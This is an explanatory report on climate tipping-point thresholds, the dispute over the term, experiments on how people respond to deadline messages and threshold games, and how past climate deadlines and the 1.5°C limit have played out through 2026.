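Threshold ranges can be turned into dates in the same way as the 1.5°C limit. Human-induced warming was 1.37°C in 2025 and rising at 0.27°C per decade. If that pace continued indefinitely, which nobody expects, warming would enter and leave each range in roughly these years:

| Element | Reaches the bottom of the range | Reaches the top of the range |
|---|---|---|
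| Warm-water corals | Already passed | 2030 |
| West Antarctic ice sheet | Already passed | 2085 |
| Greenland ice sheet | Already passed | 2100 |
| Amazon rainforest | 2030 | 2200 |
| Atlantic overturning circulation | 2026 | 2270 |

A deadline for saving the AMOC could therefore fall at almost any time in the next two and a half centuries. The deadline for each ice sheet could have passed more than a decade ago, or it could be about 60 years away or more. Only the coral range is narrow enough to give a date useful for planning, and it is the one that specialists dispute. 1.5°C is the top of the range for corals and, with deforestation, the bottom of the range for the Amazon, but the ranges give it no other special importance.

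Scientists have looked for warning signs that could give a better estimate of when a system will tip. A system near a fold recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the toy model, the ice sheet takes about four times as long to recover at F = 0.9 as at F = 0. Researchers have found signs of this slowing in records from western Greenland, the Amazon and the Atlantic, and some studies conclude that the AMOC could begin to collapse within decades. But later work on the Amazon gave mixed results, and tests on a simplified ocean model show that purely statistical warnings can be false alarms. The signals are a reason for concern, but scientists can't yet use them to predict the year a system will tip.

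*The TIPMIP Earth system model experiment protocol*, by Jones, Bossert and colleagues, describes a set of experiments for climate models. Modelling groups around the world will warm their simulated planets at 2°C per century, stop all emissions once warming reaches 2°C or 4°C, and follow the results for 300 years. In a second set of runs, they will remove CO2 until the planet has cooled to its original temperature. Because every model follows the same steps, the results should show more clearly which changes continue after emissions stop and which can be reversed.

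### Why a brief exceedance need not tip a slow system

Even if scientists knew a threshold exactly, crossing it would not always cause tipping. In the toy model, suppose the push jumps from 0 to 1.1, just past the fold, and later returns to 0. The ice sheet shrinks from its original size of 3, but it grows back if its size is still above 1 when the push ends. At a push of 1.1, the ice takes 4.2 units of time to shrink to 1. It takes 15 units at 1.01, but only 1.7 at 1.4. A small overshoot can therefore last much longer than a large one before the damage becomes permanent. In a system that responds a thousand times more slowly, these times would be a thousand times longer.

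*Climate tipping is not instantaneous* (Ritchie, Huntingford and Cox, 2025) applied this idea to the thresholds and timescales from the 2022 assessment. It compared a world that stays at its peak temperature with one that spends only 100 years above 1.5°C. The table gives the most likely number of elements that tip.

| Peak warming | Warming stays at the peak | Warming is above 1.5°C for 100 years |
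|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 4 to 7 | 2 to 4 |
| 3°C | 8 to 11 | 4 |

Elements that respond slowly can stay above their thresholds for longer without tipping. The Greenland ice sheet has one of the lowest thresholds, but in this analysis it doesn't tip unless warming stays above 1.5°C for more than 10,000 years. Corals and the sinking of water south of Greenland respond quickly, so they can withstand only a small, brief exceedance. Using central estimates, Ritchie and colleagues found that the world might avoid tipping any of the elements if warming peaked below 2.5°C and stayed above 1.5°C for less than 30 years.

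That last result is probably too hopeful. It relies on the 2022 thresholds, which put the likely loss of coral reefs at 1.5°C or more, but the 2025 estimate is 1.2°C. The analysis also assumes that every threshold is a fold, and it doesn't separately model how one tipping element can set off another. Ritchie and colleagues did not examine whether the world could cool so quickly. Returning from 2°C to 1.5°C would mean removing about 1,100 Gt of CO2, based on Reisinger's figure of 220 Gt per tenth of a degree. Even spread over a century, that is 11 Gt a year, more than five times what tree planting removes now.

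Whatever the exact counts, how long the world stays too warm matters as well as how warm it gets for slow tipping elements such as ice sheets. If governments miss 1.5°C, shortening the overshoot could still save an ice sheet. A deadline that treats crossing 1.5°C as final leaves out this possibility.

### The dispute over the term

In a critique published online in December 2024, Kopp and colleagues agree that the changes called tipping points are important and worth studying, but they think the label does more harm than good.

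Kopp and colleagues also complain that the term "tipping point" has become too vague. Researchers now use it for ice sheets, reefs, migration, electric car sales and food waste. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, warned that pressure on fossil fuels "may reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences". Kopp and colleagues doubt that anyone can learn much from a concept this broad, and would prefer scientists to specify whether a change is abrupt, irreversible or self-amplifying. They suggest calling dangers of unknown likelihood "potential surprises".

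They also argue that the thresholds are too uncertain to set targets. Despite its title, they write, the 2022 assessment found nothing physically special about 1.5°C. They propose asking what a government would do differently if it knew that a tipping point was close. Some coastal planners already prepare for rapid ice loss by using high estimates of sea-level rise, which doesn't require the concept of a tipping point. For most other tipping elements, the only options beyond faster emissions cuts are emergency measures such as solar geoengineering, which an uncertain threshold can't justify.

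Their remaining concern is that confusing the 1.5°C limit with a physical threshold may lead people to conclude that cutting emissions is pointless once warming has passed 1.5°C.

Tim Lenton, who led the first major assessment of climate tipping points in 2008 and the University of Exeter's report in 2025, replied in an email to Grist that "tipping points are real and are well established", and that readers of the critique could wrongly conclude that they don't exist. He felt that the critique misrepresented efforts to clarify the term. In his experience the idea helps people understand climate risk, and he regretted that climate scientists were arguing with each other instead of with their organised opponents.

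Tipping points exist, at least for the ice sheets, as Lenton says, and Kopp and colleagues don't deny that large parts of the Earth system could change in this way. In his reply to Grist, Lenton doesn't answer their point about targets. Researchers who study tipping largely accept that point. Jones and colleagues, for example, write that the thresholds for ice sheets are so poorly known that "formulating robust policy advice is difficult".

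Some researchers in the field share the complaint about vagueness. Börner and Dijkstra warn that the idea of tipping could follow catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that became fashionable in the 1970s and lost credibility after people applied it too loosely. Their stricter definition, like the one from 2022, partly answers the complaint for natural systems but does little to clarify terms such as "social tipping point".

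The University of Exeter's report shows how easily the confusion over 1.5°C arises. It states that every fraction of a degree matters, but it calls warming above 1.5°C a "danger zone" and says that the window for preventing tipping points is "rapidly closing". It also estimates that several thresholds could lie below 1.5°C, in which case the danger zone would have begun earlier.

Like the unknown jump in damage in the earlier example, uncertain thresholds add to the expected harm from each further fraction of a degree, and so strengthen the case for cutting emissions now. They also give governments a reason to keep any overshoot short, which would not show up in an estimate of damage based only on peak temperature. Kopp and colleagues therefore go too far if they mean that uncertain thresholds are of little use to policy. Researchers have used surveys and experiments to test the separate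 question of whether talk of tipping points moves people to act.

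## How people and groups respond to deadlines and thresholds

Campaigners hoped the "12 years" slogan would make people act, while critics expected it to frighten them into giving up. Researchers have since tested deadline and tipping-point messages on thousands of people and found little sign of despair, but these experiments provide almost no evidence about lasting behaviour. Other researchers have run games with real money, in which a group loses most of its earnings unless the players jointly reach a target. In these games, a threshold makes groups cooperate reliably only when the players know almost exactly where it is.

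### Testing the "12 years" message

Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse published the most direct test of how people respond to climate deadlines in 2021. They randomly divided more than 1,000 people from an online survey panel into three groups. One read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful action on climate change, another read a version that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing. According to the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*, readers of the deadline article saw climate change as a more severe threat than the control group did, and more strongly wanted the government to make it a priority. They also felt more able to do something about it, on their own and with others.

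The refutation also made people feel more able to act. Kohl suggests this is because it rejects the idea that action has an expiry date. Only the deadline article increased support for political action compared with the control group, but showing that it worked better than the refutation would require comparing the two articles directly. Because the control group read nothing, some of the effect may come from reading any article about climate change.

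An older experiment better isolates the effect of a deadline. Bolsen, Reifler and Shapiro, in *Discounting or Ideology?*, recruited 801 people through Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs in November 2013. All read that the climate might be close to a tipping point. Some versions of the text added that action was necessary "immediately", "within 1 year" or "within 10 years", while others gave no timeframe.

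On average, the deadline made no measurable difference to people's willingness to cut their own emissions, or to their support for an emissions cap or a bigger federal climate budget. Political ideology mattered far more. Conservatives were somewhat more supportive of new laws and spending when the deadline was further away, so a close deadline may put off some of the people campaigners most need to persuade. But the versions differed by only a few words, and about 100 people read each one, so the experiment could have missed a small effect.

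### "By 2046" or "within 20 years"

The "12 years" slogan gave the time left instead of the year 2030. Tetik and Faro (2025), in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, compared these two kinds of wording in several experiments and found that threats feel closer when people read how much time is left. King's Business School's *Is that the time?* (2026) gives the example of "water shortages by 2046" and "water shortages within 20 years", which mean the same thing in 2026.

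In one experiment, about 400 people read that at current rates of deforestation the Amazon rainforest would become a savannah either "in 41 years" or "by 2064". They rated how long the wait felt, from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long). The average was 2.17 for "in 41 years" and 2.46 for "by 2064". In another experiment, with 800 people, the wording changed how close the extinction of Andean bears felt, but it made no difference when the forecast was that the bears would be thriving.

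The effect reverses for good news about money. Among people who imagined having to pay $3,500, 62% said "in 5 months" felt sooner than "in October 2023". Among those who imagined receiving $3,500, 58% said "in 5 months" felt later. London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change* attributes the effect for threats to a sense that time is counting down.

Two of the experiments measured what people did. Tetik and Faro worked with a news service to send 23,035 users a notification that drought would displace 700 million people, either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". Of those who saw the date, 1.9% clicked on the article, compared with 2.5% of those who saw the time left. The second wording drew about a third more clicks, but that is only six more per thousand people, and clicking on an article is a much smaller step than changing how one votes or travels.

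In the other experiment, 295 people chose whether a possible $100 donation should go to a charity that protects Andean bears or one that protects sea turtles. When the forecast for the bears gave the time left, 54% chose the bears, compared with 41% when it gave a date. The wording affected which endangered species people chose to help, but the experiment doesn't show that it would make people give more in total.

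Despite these results, 93% of the headlines that the researchers analysed gave dates. Faro suggests that editors may not want a figure that needs updating. The "12 years" slogan has this problem because it meant 2030 only in 2018. Each year that people repeat it unchanged, the deadline it implies moves a year later.

### Messages about tipping points

Formanski and colleagues (2022) tested whether tipping points alarm people more than gradual warming does. They compared how 381 participants responded to a forecast of steady warming or to one in which warming speeds up after passing tipping points. People who saw the tipping-point forecast considered abrupt change more likely. But Bellamy (2023) notes in *Public perceptions of climate tipping points* that these participants did not see climate change as more catastrophic or less controllable.

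The participants could also pledge part of a possible €50 prize to an environmental group. Those who saw either forecast pledged about €7 more than those who saw no message, and the tipping-point forecast did not increase pledges more than the steady one. Most participants were already very worried about climate change, so a message could do little to increase their worry.

Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, found a very small effect in a larger and more varied sample of 851 Norwegian adults. Half read about tipping points for two or three minutes, and the other half read a text of similar length about climate change in general. Concern rose by about 0.09 points on a five-point scale in the first group and did not change in the second. The estimated effect is 0.14 standard deviations (range 0.00 to 0.27). A standard deviation measures how widely people's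 answers vary, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. Much of the change came from already concerned people becoming more concerned.

These effects may be weak partly because few people know what a climate tipping point is. Only 13% of the Norwegians could give a correct example or name a correct feature. Bellamy gave 1,773 British adults an easier test, asking which of ten listed tipping points they had heard of. More than half recognised the loss of Arctic sea ice, which most researchers no longer count as a tipping point, but only about 20% recognised the slowdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation. A quarter had heard of none of the ten.

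Bellamy also asked how effectively humanity would respond to climate change in general and to tipping points in particular.

| Expected response | Climate change in general | Tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Ineffective | 46.1% | 49.2% |
| Don't know | 10.7% | 15.7% |

Kopp and colleagues cite this survey to support their view that talk of tipping points is a poor way to prompt action. The answers show more doubt about tipping points, but more than half of the drop in confidence was a shift to "don't know", and only about a third was a shift to "ineffective". Despite this doubt, majorities supported all six climate policies in the survey, from solar geoengineering (56%) to energy efficiency (83%). Everyone in the survey had just read about tipping points, so it can't show whether reading about them raised or lowered support.

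### When gradual change looks sudden

The way scientists display data can make people see a threshold that isn't there. In *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people graphs of an invented town with cold winters and a lake for skating. One group saw the average winter temperature for each year from 1939 to 2019, while the other saw only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs so that the trend was equally strong in both.

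People who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperature data. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, nearly three times the effect in the Norwegian study. The lake group even thought temperatures had risen more, although they had seen no temperature data. The gap was similar in a second experiment with records from real lakes.

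A third experiment, with 398 people, suggests a reason. The researchers generated both kinds of data with a constant rate of change, but 73% of the people who saw the lake data thought there had been a sudden shift, as did 56% of those who saw the temperature data. In both groups, people who perceived a shift rated the impact higher.

The 1.5°C limit also turns a continuous measurement into a yes-or-no question. Liu and colleagues did not test the limit, but if people respond to it as they do to records of whether a lake froze, it alarms them partly by giving a false impression of sudden change. Liu and colleagues recommend yes-or-no displays because the data in them are accurate. Freezing is a physical change that matters to people who skate on the lake. A yes-or-no display is more likely to mislead when it shows whether warming has passed 1.5°C, which marks no such change.

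### Despair and lasting behaviour

None of these experiments found that a message about a deadline or a tipping point made the average person feel helpless. But in an earlier study of 287 people at the University of East Anglia, published in 2011, Bellamy and Mike Hulme found that tipping points evoked a strong narrative of helplessness and societal collapse. People at one university may not be typical of the public. The averages in the experiments could also hide a minority who despair while others become more motivated.

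The bigger gap in the evidence is long-term effects, because in most of these experiments people read one short message and answered questions within minutes. Supporters of the school strikes heard about the 12 years repeatedly, for months or years, from people they trusted. Testing a single article can't show whether such repetition builds commitment or wears people out. The only actions these researchers measured were clicks and small donations, and nobody checked whether participants later voted differently, flew less or joined a campaign.

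Even an immediate response can be mixed. Bellamy describes a study of 404 people who watched *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which the Atlantic circulation shuts down. They became more concerned about climate change but came to think that abrupt changes were less likely and further away. The experiments therefore count against the prediction that deadlines cause widespread despair, but are weak evidence that deadlines lead people to act.

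### A game with a shared target

People or governments who want to prevent a disaster may still hold back if they expect others to do too little, or if they hope to benefit from others' efforts without contributing, which economists call free riding. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed a game called the collective-risk dilemma to study this problem. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the rules. Six players start with €40 each and have ten rounds to pay a combined €120 into a common fund. Each player pays €0, €2 or €4 per round. If the group reaches the target, the players keep whatever money they have left. If it falls short, they lose that money with a probability of 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

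If everyone pays an equal share of €20, each player keeps €20. If nobody pays, each player keeps an average of €36 when the risk of losing the money is 10%, €20 when it is 50%, and €4 when it is 90%. Players are therefore clearly better off cooperating only when the risk is 90%.

Even in that version, only about half of the groups reached the target. Players contributed more when the risk was higher, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, but most groups narrowly missed the target. This is the worst way to fail, because the players have already given up nearly half of their money and will probably lose the rest.

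Groups are better at avoiding a shared catastrophe when their members can communicate. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes a version of the game by Tavoni and colleagues in which the computer made three of the six players pay the maximum in the first three rounds and the other three pay nothing. When the players could then choose for themselves, those left richer went on paying much less than those left poorer. But groups avoided the catastrophe far more often if players could announce how much they intended to pay, even though the announcements weren't binding. The rich could signal that they would make up the difference, and the poor were willing to believe them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports another experiment in which groups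 did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, although this did not change the behaviour of committed free riders.

### Why a known threshold supports cooperation

Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used a different game to find out how precisely players need to know the threshold. They divided 500 students in Germany into 50 groups of ten. Each player started with €31 and could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, each representing a cut in emissions. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. If the group bought too few chips to reach the threshold, every player lost €15.

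Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips and the other nine players buy 15 each, which makes 135. The tenth player can complete the total by buying 15 chips for €6. Holding back would save at most €6 but trigger the €15 loss. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, with every number equally likely. The players can be certain of avoiding catastrophe only if all ten buy 20 chips each. If nine of them do so, the tenth can leave out the ten expensive chips and raise the risk of catastrophe by only ten percentage points. The table shows the tenth player's average earnings in both cases.

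| The tenth player buys | Threshold is 150, others buy 15 each | Threshold is between 100 and 200, others buy 20 each |
|---|---|---|
| A full share | €32.50 | €30.00 |
| Only the ten cheap chips | €22.25 | €38.00 |
| Nothing | €22.75 | €37.00 |

With a known threshold, a player who expects the others to do their part earns the most by doing the same. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because anyone who breaks it loses money. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Cooperation can still fail if the players expect each other to buy nothing, because each then does best by buying nothing too, and everyone ends up with €16.

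With the uncertain threshold, a player who buys only the cheap chips earns €8 more than one who buys a full share. If all ten players buy only the cheap chips, the group buys 100 chips, the catastrophe is certain and each player ends up with €20 instead of the €30 they could have had. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if they all cooperated but each player gains by free riding.

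*Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* applies the coordination game to large emitters such as China and the United States. If there were a known threshold at 2°C, and one of these countries were confident that enough others would cut their emissions, it would be in that country's own interest to make the cuts that prevented catastrophe.

### How much uncertainty cooperation can survive

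Players stop having a selfish reason to cooperate when an extra €1 chip returns less than €1 to its buyer. If the threshold could lie anywhere between 145 and 155, each extra chip in that range lowers the risk of losing €15 by ten percentage points. That reduction is worth €1.50 to the buyer, and every chip also returns €0.05, so the buyer gets €1.55 for €1. If the range is 140 to 160, the chip lowers the risk by only five percentage points and is worth €0.80 in total to the buyer. The ten players together would still gain €8 from it, but no individual has a selfish reason to buy it.

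Barrett and Dannenberg tested five levels of uncertainty, with ten groups for each. The average threshold was 150 at every level. Before buying chips, players announced how many they intended to buy.

| Threshold | Value of one more €1 chip to its buyer | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who bought at least as many chips as they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 for the chip that completes the total | 8 of 10 | 98% |
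| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the calculation predicts. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, the six groups that fell short of full safety still had at least a 30% chance of avoiding catastrophe. When it was between 140 and 160, every group failed. Trust also declined. With the widest range, fewer than one in five players kept their word, and most bought either no chips or only the ten cheap ones.

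Uncertainty about the size of the loss is much less harmful. Suppose the players know the threshold but not whether they would lose €10 or €20 by missing it. The chip that completes the total still saves each player €15 on average, so they have the same reason to buy it. In an earlier experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), groups that knew the threshold almost always avoided the catastrophe, even when they didn't know how bad it would be, but cooperation collapsed when they didn't know where the threshold was.

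### Warnings and milestones

If scientists detected that a tipping point was close, governments would know the threshold more precisely. Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether such a warning would come too late to restore cooperation. They recruited 240 people at an Australian university and gave them $40 each to play a ten-round game in groups of six. A group that missed the threshold lost 90% of its remaining money. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120, while the others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups unexpectedly received a narrower range.

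The table shows how many of the ten groups in each of the four versions paid in at least $120, the average threshold in every version.

| What the players knew | Average group total | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | $124 | 70% |

The precise warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game, while the vaguer one made no reliable difference. But with only ten groups in each version, the gap between 30% and 70% could be due to chance. The 70% figure also overstates how safe those groups were, because $120 was the middle of their range and gave them an even chance of avoiding the loss. Complete safety would have cost $132, or $22 per player. Only 20% of the groups paid that much, although it was $2 per player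 more than an equal share of $120.

The groups that received no warning still paid in $101 on average, compared with the roughly $11 predicted for purely self-interested players. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite earlier research in which groups with an uncertain threshold cooperated more than groups with no threshold. Talk of dangerous climate change may therefore have led governments to do more than they would have done about gradual warming, even if what they do isn't enough to avoid crossing a threshold.

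Some evidence supports milestones too. In another experiment by Milinski and colleagues, some groups also had to reach an intermediate target by the middle of the game. Their contributions peaked at that point, dropped sharply and then rose again. These groups were modestly more likely to reach the final target. This fits the case for interim goals such as cutting emissions by 45% by 2030, but the drop after the milestone suggests that effort may slacken once a date has passed.

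### From the laboratory to climate treaties

Climate thresholds are far less certain than the ones that kept groups cooperating in the laboratory. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, players no longer gained by cooperating when the range was wider than about 16 chips, or a tenth of the average threshold. For warm-water corals, the width of the estimated range is about 40% of the central estimate. For the Greenland ice sheet, it is more than 100%. Climate Central reports Barrett's view that uncertainty about the threshold would have to fall almost to zero to transform the climate negotiations, and that it will never fall that far.

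This conclusion depends on what is at stake. The widest range at which buying the expensive chips still pays is the loss divided by the net cost of a chip to its buyer:

€15 ÷ (€1 − €0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

If the loss were €95, cooperation could hold even if the threshold might be anywhere between 100 and 200. A group can therefore keep cooperating despite wide uncertainty about the threshold, as long as each member expects to lose enough in the catastrophe. This condition is hard to meet for climate change, because the governments that pay for emissions cuts now will be out of office long before most of the ice melts.

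The games also assume that there is a single threshold and that all the harm comes from missing it. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* justifies this by describing climate policy as a game in which the world either succeeds or fails to limit warming to 1.5°C. That limit is exact, like the threshold that worked best in the laboratory, but crossing it doesn't trigger an automatic loss that would punish free riders. Natural thresholds could bring such a loss, but they are too uncertain. Governments therefore lack the combination of an exact threshold and an automatic loss that made cooperation self-enforcing in the games.

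Treaties differ from these games in many other ways. The players were mostly students, who risked a few tens of euros or dollars and learned the outcome within the hour. Countries differ enormously in wealth, past emissions and how much they would suffer, and their governments answer to voters and industries at home. All of this makes cooperation harder. But governments also negotiate for decades, can see what others have done and can punish those that break their promises, which Barrett and Dannenberg's players could not do. The games' exact success rates are therefore a poor guide to real negotiations. The reason uncertainty weakens cooperation is more likely to apply to them, because it follows from the incentives and not from who is playing.

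Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that if nature doesn't provide a clear punishment, a treaty has to provide one. Their example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer and restricts trade with countries that don't join. A country that stays out loses access to markets straight away, whether or not scientists know how much damage the ozone layer can take.

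## What happened when dates passed and the limit came near

Nobody can yet say what will follow the most famous climate deadline, 2030, but several earlier deadlines have already passed.

### Three years to 2020

In June 2017 *Nature* published the essay "Three years to safeguard our climate". Its lead author, Christiana Figueres, had headed the UN climate secretariat when governments adopted the Paris Agreement, and more than 60 other people signed the essay. Figueres, Schellnhuber and colleagues (2017) warned that if emissions kept rising after 2020, or even stayed level, the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable". They wrote that the importance of 2020 had "more to do with physics than politics".

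The date came from a carbon budget. The essay put the remaining budget at between 150 and 1,050 Gt of CO2, a range that covered both 1.5°C and "well below 2°C". At 41 Gt a year, the midpoint of 600 Gt would last 15 years, and a later peak in emissions would require a steeper fall afterwards. A few weeks earlier, Rahmstorf and Levermann (2017), one of whom also co-wrote the essay, had calculated in *Why global emissions must peak by 2020* that a 2020 peak would leave about twenty years to reach zero on a budget of 600 Gt. They considered the Paris goals realistic only if emissions peaked by then. The choice of 2020 therefore also depended on a judgment about how fast societies can cut emissions, which is partly a political question.

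Figueres and colleagues also set milestones for 2020. When the three years were up, Jesse Reynolds, an environmental policy researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, checked whether they had been met in *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines*, published by Legal Planet.

| Milestone for 2020 | Latest figure Reynolds found |
|---|---|
| Renewables supply at least 30% of electricity | 26.4% in 2019 |
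| Electric vehicles are at least 15% of new car sales | 2.6% in 2019 |
| Cities bring 3% of buildings a year to zero or near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% renovated to any standard in 2019 |
| Finance for climate action reaches $1 trillion a year | $546 billion in 2018 |
| Yearly sales of green bonds exceed $810 billion | About $255 billion in 2019 |

The world was not on track for any of these milestones. Others were too vague to check, such as heavy industry "developing and publishing plans" to cut emissions. Global emissions fell in 2020, but only because the pandemic had shut down much of the economy, and they soon rebounded.

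The essay's main claim was partly right. According to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the world can no longer limit warming to 1.5°C without substantial overshoot. But in one UNEP pathway, emissions cuts that begin five years after the essay's deadline still have a two-in-three chance of keeping peak warming to 1.9°C.

Johan Rockström, who also co-wrote the essay, told Inside Climate News in 2025 that there had still been room in 2015 to bend the emissions curve by 2020, but "we have failed". He also said that scientists had to "declare failure" to political leaders, according to an AFP report carried by eNCA. After the 2025 climate summit, he set a new date. He said in a statement from PIK that the only chance of keeping 1.5°C within reach was to turn global emissions downward in 2026 and then cut them by at least 5% a year.

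### Other dates that expired

UNEP's annual Emissions Gap Report compares countries' climate pledges with the cuts needed to meet the Paris goals. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) links to its coverage of past editions. In 2016, the message was that only three years remained to save the 1.5°C target. Three years later, in 2019, the target was "slipping out of reach".

The newspapers that gave the world 14 days in 2009 also said emissions had to peak within five to ten years, or by 2019 at the latest. Emissions did not peak by then, and UNEP considers it too soon to say that they are peaking now. But the newspapers wanted to limit warming to 2°C, and the carbon budget for an even chance of that would still last 25 years at current emissions. The delay has made the 2°C limit much harder to meet, but it did not make failure certain in 2009 or in 2019.

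Some deadlines are too vague to judge right or wrong. Reynolds quotes a 2006 report that Al Gore believed the world would reach "a point of no return" unless it took drastic measures within ten years. Rahmstorf and Levermann wrote in 2017 that the West Antarctic ice sheet had probably already been destabilised, which might count as such a point. But governments can still choose between very different amounts of warming, which suggests the world has not reached one.

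A more precise target was still in use six years after its date. The IPCC had indicated that developed countries should cut their emissions to 25% to 40% below the 1990 level by 2020. They didn't, and UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft text from the November 2026 climate summit, recalled this "with concern". Negotiators could still criticize those countries for missing the target because it specified who had to cut emissions, by how much and by when.

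### From avoiding overshoot to limiting it

For years, senior officials avoided saying that warming would pass 1.5°C. Patricia Espinosa, who succeeded Figueres as the UN's climate chief, told AFP in 2025: "I didn't want to give the impression that it's okay if we overshoot."

That November the UN secretary-general called a temporary overshoot "now inevitable" (Guterres (2025), in *With Costs Falling, Investments Rising, Renewables Are ‘Rewriting the Rules’ of Energy*). Anne Olhoff, the lead author of that year's gap report, said deep cuts could delay the overshoot but no longer avoid it entirely, according to Dawn. In September 2026 UNEP said in a separate report on overshoot that the "policy challenge has shifted from avoiding overshoot to navigating it." The report kept 1.5°C as the "central benchmark for climate ambition", according to Argus Media's *World to exceed 1.5°C rise in ‘next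 few years’* (2026).

The next gap report came out on 21 October 2026. Its summary, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reproduces, concludes that the world has "lost" its chance of meeting the limit with at most a limited overshoot. This was because emissions had not fallen. In 2025 the world emitted greenhouse gases equivalent to 58.4 Gt of CO2, about the same as in 2024. The hot year of 2024 was not the reason, because UNEP judges the limit by averages over several decades.

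"Lost" is also partly a judgment about feasibility. UNEP defines limited overshoot as passing 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C, so warming would have to peak below 1.6°C. Forster and colleagues' even-odds budget for 1.6°C is 320 Gt. If emissions had fallen in a straight line from the start of 2026, the budget would have lasted about 15 years:

2 × 320 ÷ 42 ≈ 15.2 years

The world would have to cut its CO2 emissions by 2.8 Gt every year and reach zero in early 2041. These cuts would fit within the carbon budget, but they would be far faster than anything governments have planned. UNEP's new pathways also limit how quickly countries can build wind, solar and nuclear power in the near term. Rogelj (2026), a lead author of the report, says these limits reflect current trends and projects already in the pipeline. UNEP is very probably right, but its conclusion is about what the world can realistically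 do, and readers could easily mistake it for a conclusion about the climate.

UNRIC, a UN information office, went further than the report with a headline in *Climate* (2026) that the 1.5°C goal "is no longer viable", although UNEP considers its new scenario "still aligned" with the Paris Agreement.

At COP31, the climate summit held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026, governments did not adopt the main agreement. A draft expressed "deep concern" that peak warming was projected to exceed 1.5°C, resolved to limit the size and length of any overshoot, and planned a high-level meeting on the subject. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the agreement in the final hours, and it lacked clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya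 pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU, which they say threatened to walk out unless the text mentioned a transition away from fossil fuels. They report that many developing countries would have accepted the agreement despite its weak promises on finance.

### Meeting the limit in 2100

UNEP now measures pledges against a scenario with the "lowest possible" overshoot, in which warming peaks around mid-century and returns to 1.5°C by 2100.

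| | Earlier benchmark | 2026 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Year when rapid cuts begin | 2020 | 2025 |
| Peak warming | About 1.6°C | 1.7°C to 1.8°C |
| Average cut needed each year | 5.0% (2019 to 2030) | 5.7% (2025 to 2035) |
| Gap between pledges and benchmark in 2035 | 25 Gt of CO2 equivalent | 16 Gt of CO2 equivalent |

The gap shrank by more than a third because the benchmark now allows more warming. Rogelj warns that the smaller gap is "NOT a sign of progress".

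The new benchmark is already getting harder to meet, too. It requires emissions to fall by 18% between 2025 and 2030, or 3.9% a year. If emissions stay level in 2026, they will have to fall by 4.8% a year over the remaining four years. Even if countries carry out their current pledges in full, emissions would fall by only 5% to 8% by 2030. Since five years of current emissions add about 0.1°C, a similar revision in 2031 might have to allow a peak of 1.8°C to 1.9°C.

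Asayama and colleagues predicted in 2019 that governments would extend the deadline by counting from a later return to 1.5°C. UNEP's scientists, rather than governments, have since made this change to the benchmark, and they said plainly that a later return leaves the world worse off. They had good reason to make the change, because a benchmark that nobody can meet can't show which plans are better. Under the new one, plans with a lower peak and a shorter overshoot score better.

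The drawback is that no one can check the promise in time. If warming passes 1.5°C around 2030 and returns to it in 2100, the overshoot will last about 70 years, and few of the ministers who make the promise will be alive to answer for it. That is also more than twice as long as the overshoot that Ritchie and colleagues thought might not trigger any tipping points.

### Counting on later removal

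The new scenario requires removing roughly 320 Gt of CO2 from the air this century and storing it permanently. Spread evenly over 75 years, that is more than 4 Gt a year, about twice what tree planting removes now. UNEP says it is uncertain whether the world can do this.

Even 320 Gt may be too little. At Reisinger's figure of 220 Gt for each 0.1°C, removing 320 Gt would cool the planet by about 0.15°C, but the peak is 0.2°C to 0.3°C above the limit. UNEP's use of different odds for the two temperatures probably explains part of the difference. Warming has a 66% chance of peaking at no more than 1.7°C to 1.8°C, but only about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. A 66% chance of returning would require more removal.

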